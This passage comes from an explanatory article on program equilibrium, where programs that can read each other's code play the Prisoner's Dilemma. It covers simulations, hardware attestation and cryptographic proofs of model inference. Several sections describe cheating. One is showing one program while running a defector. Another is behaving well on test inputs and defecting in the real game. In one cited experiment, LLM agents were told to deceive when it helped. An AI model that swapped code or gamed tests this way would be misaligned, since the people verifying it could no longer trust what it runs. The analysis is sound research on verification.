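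Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than average. All 1,000 populations, each with a random starting mix, reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program called TitForTatBot.

The result held up fairly well when the set-up changed. One variation added two "troll" programs, one of which rewards unconditional defectors and penalises DUPOC by cooperating with everyone except DUPOC. In that variation, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. With two more proof-based programs, the figure returned to 100%. Two pairings among the original eight programs depend on the unsolved question of whether a proof of a failed search fits within the budget. The main runs assumed that it doesn't. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations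 reached full cooperation, and the rest were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

These simulations are good evidence that cooperation can beat defection among these programs, but they provide little evidence about bargaining. None of the eight programs randomises, so none can hold out for a 60% plan. The payoffs also don't account for the computation needed to search for proofs. Once everyone cooperates, DUPOC and an unconditional cooperator both earn 2, so even a small deduction for computation would favour the unconditional cooperator. DUPOC could then become rare enough for defectors to return. Also, a player who can submit a program only once can't wait for a population to evolve.

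### What people submit

The tournaments that Filan and Oesterheld discussed give some idea of what happens when people haven't coordinated. Many entrants relied on simple text checks instead of settling on a shared cooperative program. Alex Mennen ran an early tournament on LessWrong in 2013, and Duclaux and colleagues took some of their programs from it. Filan entered a tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site.

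The Manifold tournament also rewarded coordination among one person's own programs. People could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in such tournaments do nothing useful. The stakes were small, so careful designers with more to lose might do better. But he thought a player in one of these tournaments should mostly try to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally.

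## What if the code shown is not what runs, or is a neural network?

Being able to analyse a program easily doesn't help if a different program plays. Suppose Row shows Column the code of DUPOC but runs a program that always defects. Column's DUPOC finds a proof that the code it was shown will cooperate, so it cooperates. Row gets 3 and Column gets −1. The proof is correct but concerns a program that isn't playing, so a larger budget or a better proof system wouldn't have helped.

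### When nobody can detect a switch

Duclaux and colleagues study a version of the program game in which each program receives some information about its opponent, which may be less than the full code. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action they want. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

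Mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because Row could switch to a program that looks the same but defects. Column's program would receive the same information as before, so it would still cooperate, and Row would get 3 instead of 2. An outcome in which only one player cooperates can't be an equilibrium either, because the cooperating player gets −1 and could get at least 0 by always defecting.

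This argument uses only Row's ability to cheat, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it isn't enough for one player to be verifiable. Letting Column see only how Row's program behaves on test inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects in the real game. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from the real game.

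However, verification can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose Column notices a switch before moving with probability c, and defects after noticing one. Row gets 3(1 − c) on average by cheating and 2 by playing honestly, so Row gains nothing by cheating if c is at least 1/3. Column would still get −1 whenever a cheat went unnoticed.

### Neutral arenas

The players could send their programs to a neutral arena, which runs them against each other and reveals only the result. In the tournament that Filan entered, the organisers likewise ran the programs that players submitted.

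An arena also helps with the objection that owners won't reveal their secrets. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms don't want competitors to know how their bots work, because trading is usually a zero-sum game. Players in such a game have nothing to gain from cooperating. In other games, a firm could write a separate negotiating program for the arena and keep its main system private. The firm would have a reason to make the negotiator easy to analyse, since DUPOC defects against programs it can't analyse.

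The players have to trust the arena to run the right code and keep it secret. They also need some guarantee that everyone will abide by the result. If the arena only announces that both programs cooperate, the players are back in the original dilemma, and each gains a point by defecting. The arena must therefore make the moves itself, for example by holding both players' money. But an arena with that much power could also enforce an ordinary contract to cooperate, so much of the cooperation that program equilibrium was supposed to produce would come from enforcement.

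An arena with enough computing power could also run large models, but only if their owners handed over the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Otherwise the owners would have to send a smaller program in the model's place.

### Jointly built machines

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies, which can either trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement, and the parties miss opportunities when one knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the company's managers serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could do it by creating a third AI.

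In a simple model of this idea, each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text it receives. The players then decide whether to hand over their resources, and a machine moves for those who do. Suppose both players send a program that cooperates if both have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand them over, each gets 2. If Row holds back and defects, the machine defects for Column, and Row gets 0.

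Neither player has to prove anything about their existing code, but they must agree on a text, as with CliqueBot, and both must be able to monitor the construction. Each must also know that the other has handed over all their resources, because a player could use anything held back to defect later. For large models, this is still a thought experiment. Two companies could load an agreed set of weights onto a shared machine, but they would need to know that the machine runs those weights.

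### Hardware attestation

Some chips can provide evidence of what they run. Such a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the software can't read. The other player can then check whether the fingerprint matches the code they inspected.

According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review by the company noze, hardware attestation is already available for AI models. However, the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if a player with a reason to cheat owns the chip. The players could use a data centre that neither controls, but they would then have to trust its operator as well as the chip's manufacturer.

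Row could also pass the check and then restart the machine with a program that defects. To prevent this, the chip can hold a signing key that only the inspected program can use. Whoever receives the moves must then reject any that lack that key's signature.

### Cryptographic proofs of execution

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The owner of a model first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. Later, the owner can prove that the model with this fingerprint produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. If Row replaced the model after Column inspected it, the new model wouldn't match the fingerprint.

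Until recently, such proofs were slow even for fairly small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation, so a single check may miss a change elsewhere.

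*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that complete replies came from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Anyone can check the proof in about 19 seconds on one processor core, without the weights.

Sable works with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run. Its most likely token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so the players would have to inspect and run the whole-number version itself. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

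FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers the choice of one token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. One token is enough to choose between cooperating and defecting, but the opponent's code would have to fit in that passage. FlashProve can also serve at most 688,127 batches from one hidden commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is designed for commercial AI services, removes this limit.

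These systems make substitution much harder, even for large models, but they don't enforce the game's rules. Someone has to refuse any move that arrives without a valid proof, because if Column finds out only afterwards that Row cheated, Column has already lost a point. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the model secret, cover the model's calculation but not the software around it. The players would have to use the proved reply itself as the move, or other software could change "cooperate" to "defect" before the move is played.

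If Row hides the weights, Column also can't reason about them before the game. Even if Row publishes them, Column can use a matching fingerprint to confirm which network is running, but not to predict what it will do.

### What could anyone prove about a neural network?

Joey Marcellino argued on LessWrong that if an AI's "source code" is a neural network, it isn't clear that proving things about it is computationally feasible. Someone replied that superintelligent systems might not be neural networks.

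A neural network with fixed weights and no randomness is a calculation, so a record of one run proves what it does with one input. But the record can be enormous. In Sable, a run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B produces about 600 billion numbers. The Löb argument also needs more than a record, because it starts from the rule written in DUPOC's code. A network may have learned to follow the same rule, but the rule isn't written out in its weights, so someone would have to prove that the network follows it.

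It is also hard for one network to read another's weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. First, a network needs a huge input layer to take in another network's weights. This makes it larger, so the other network must grow to read it, and so on. Second, very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

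Oesterheld told Filan that he likes the proof-based approach, but asked "what programs can one really prove things about?" Filan replied that the proofs are meant to represent players' good beliefs about each other, which may not be exact proofs. The hope is that something like Löb's theorem still holds for such beliefs, though Filan wasn't sure it does. Oesterheld agreed with this more metaphorical reading, and said it means the mathematical model differs somewhat from how things would actually work.

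Critch and colleagues identify three abilities that a reasoner needs for the bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply:

1. It can represent numbers and computable functions, and can introduce and expand abbreviations.
2. It has a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs.
3. It can represent these derivations as objects and refer to what they cost, for example in time.

They consider these to be features of general intelligence, because a reasoner that lacks one would become better at deduction by gaining it. This gives some reason to expect the results to extend beyond formal proofs. But none of the three abilities requires the reasoner's beliefs to be true. DUPOC is unexploitable because its proof system is sound, whereas a reasoner with all three abilities could still mistake a defector for a cooperator and get −1.

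### Cooperation with a probability

Critch and colleagues also show that the results don't depend on programs behaving with certainty. Each copy of the probabilistic DUPOC described earlier requires the other program to cooperate with some probability q, and then matches that probability. If q is at least 0.5 and the proof budget is large enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

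Suppose q is 0.95. Each program then defects 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one defects is at most 10%, and the chance that both cooperate is at least 90%. If the programs' random choices are independent, the chance that both cooperate is 0.95², or 90.25%. Each player gets 1.9 on average, slightly less than the 2 they would get if both always cooperated.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions with only an imperfect view of each other might cooperate in a similar way. The theorem doesn't quite show this, because only the programs' actions are uncertain. Each program still has an exact proof of the other's probability of cooperating. An observer who is 95% confident in their reading of a neural network has no such proof.

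### Networks that write programs

A neural network could instead write a short program to play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. They first gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

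OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. This is good evidence that the model could follow the code's logic, but it was still wrong about roughly one in six programs in the second case. The task was also easier than a program game, because the opponent was a fixed cooperator that didn't read anyone's code, and nobody had written the strategies to mislead the model.

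In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The experiment had ten runs of ten rounds, and in each round the programs played a ten-step game. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. But because the agents met repeatedly, they could also punish defection later, which players of a one-shot game can't do.

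Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to its opponent's code, then improve it using error messages and the results of play. In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome, with combined payoffs of 6.0 in one game and 22.0 in another. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together, results varied widely and got worse in later stages.

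Neither player in these games could gain at the other's expense, so the experiments don't test whether code can prevent defection. The language model also read the opponent's code only while writing its program, and the finished program played without reading it.

In both studies, the program that the network writes is readable, but the network itself remains opaque. A readable program may be enough if something binds the player to it. If the network can overrule or replace the program before the move, a proof about the program does not guarantee what the network will do.

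### Responding to parameters directly

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) lets players respond to each other's parameters instead of written programs. In the simplest version, each player chooses one number. An S-shaped function converts Row's number plus γ times Column's into Row's probability of cooperating, and Column's probability is calculated the same way. A higher γ makes each player respond more strongly to the other.

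Each player repeatedly adjusts their number to raise their own payoff. Increasing the number makes both players more likely to cooperate. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 when the other cooperates. If both start with the same probability of cooperating, the adjustments therefore lead towards cooperation when γ is above 1/3. Todorov and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, which give a threshold of 3/7 when both players start at a probability of one half. Their simulations switched from defection to cooperation close to that value.

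Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, though. With these payoffs and a γ of 0.7, a player could gain about 1 by deviating from the cooperative end point, while with a γ of 1.5, that point was an equilibrium.

They then added a small neural network with four hidden units and let the learning process also adjust how strongly players responded to each other. Players learned to cooperate when this response started out strong, but not reliably when it started at zero. The players do respond directly to parameters, but the formula already determines what the main parameter means, so the result doesn't show how to read a network with billions of weights.

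### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other. They used the eight programs from their evolutionary simulations, but gave each program only the probability that it was facing each of the eight. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full information.

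They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. One kind of information made programs that behave alike hard to distinguish, and another did the same for programs with similar code.

At a caution level of 0.8, with information based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information based on behaviour and 0.07 for information based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

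So cooperation can survive a good deal of uncertainty. But a version of DUPOC that acts on probabilities can be exploited, unlike the original, because its actual opponent may be a defector to which it assigned a low probability.

All eight programs in the experiment are short and known in advance, and the researchers supply the probabilities, so the experiment doesn't make neural networks legible either. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these programs and large language models, but they expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, to help identify parts of a model's computation that others could use to predict its behaviour.
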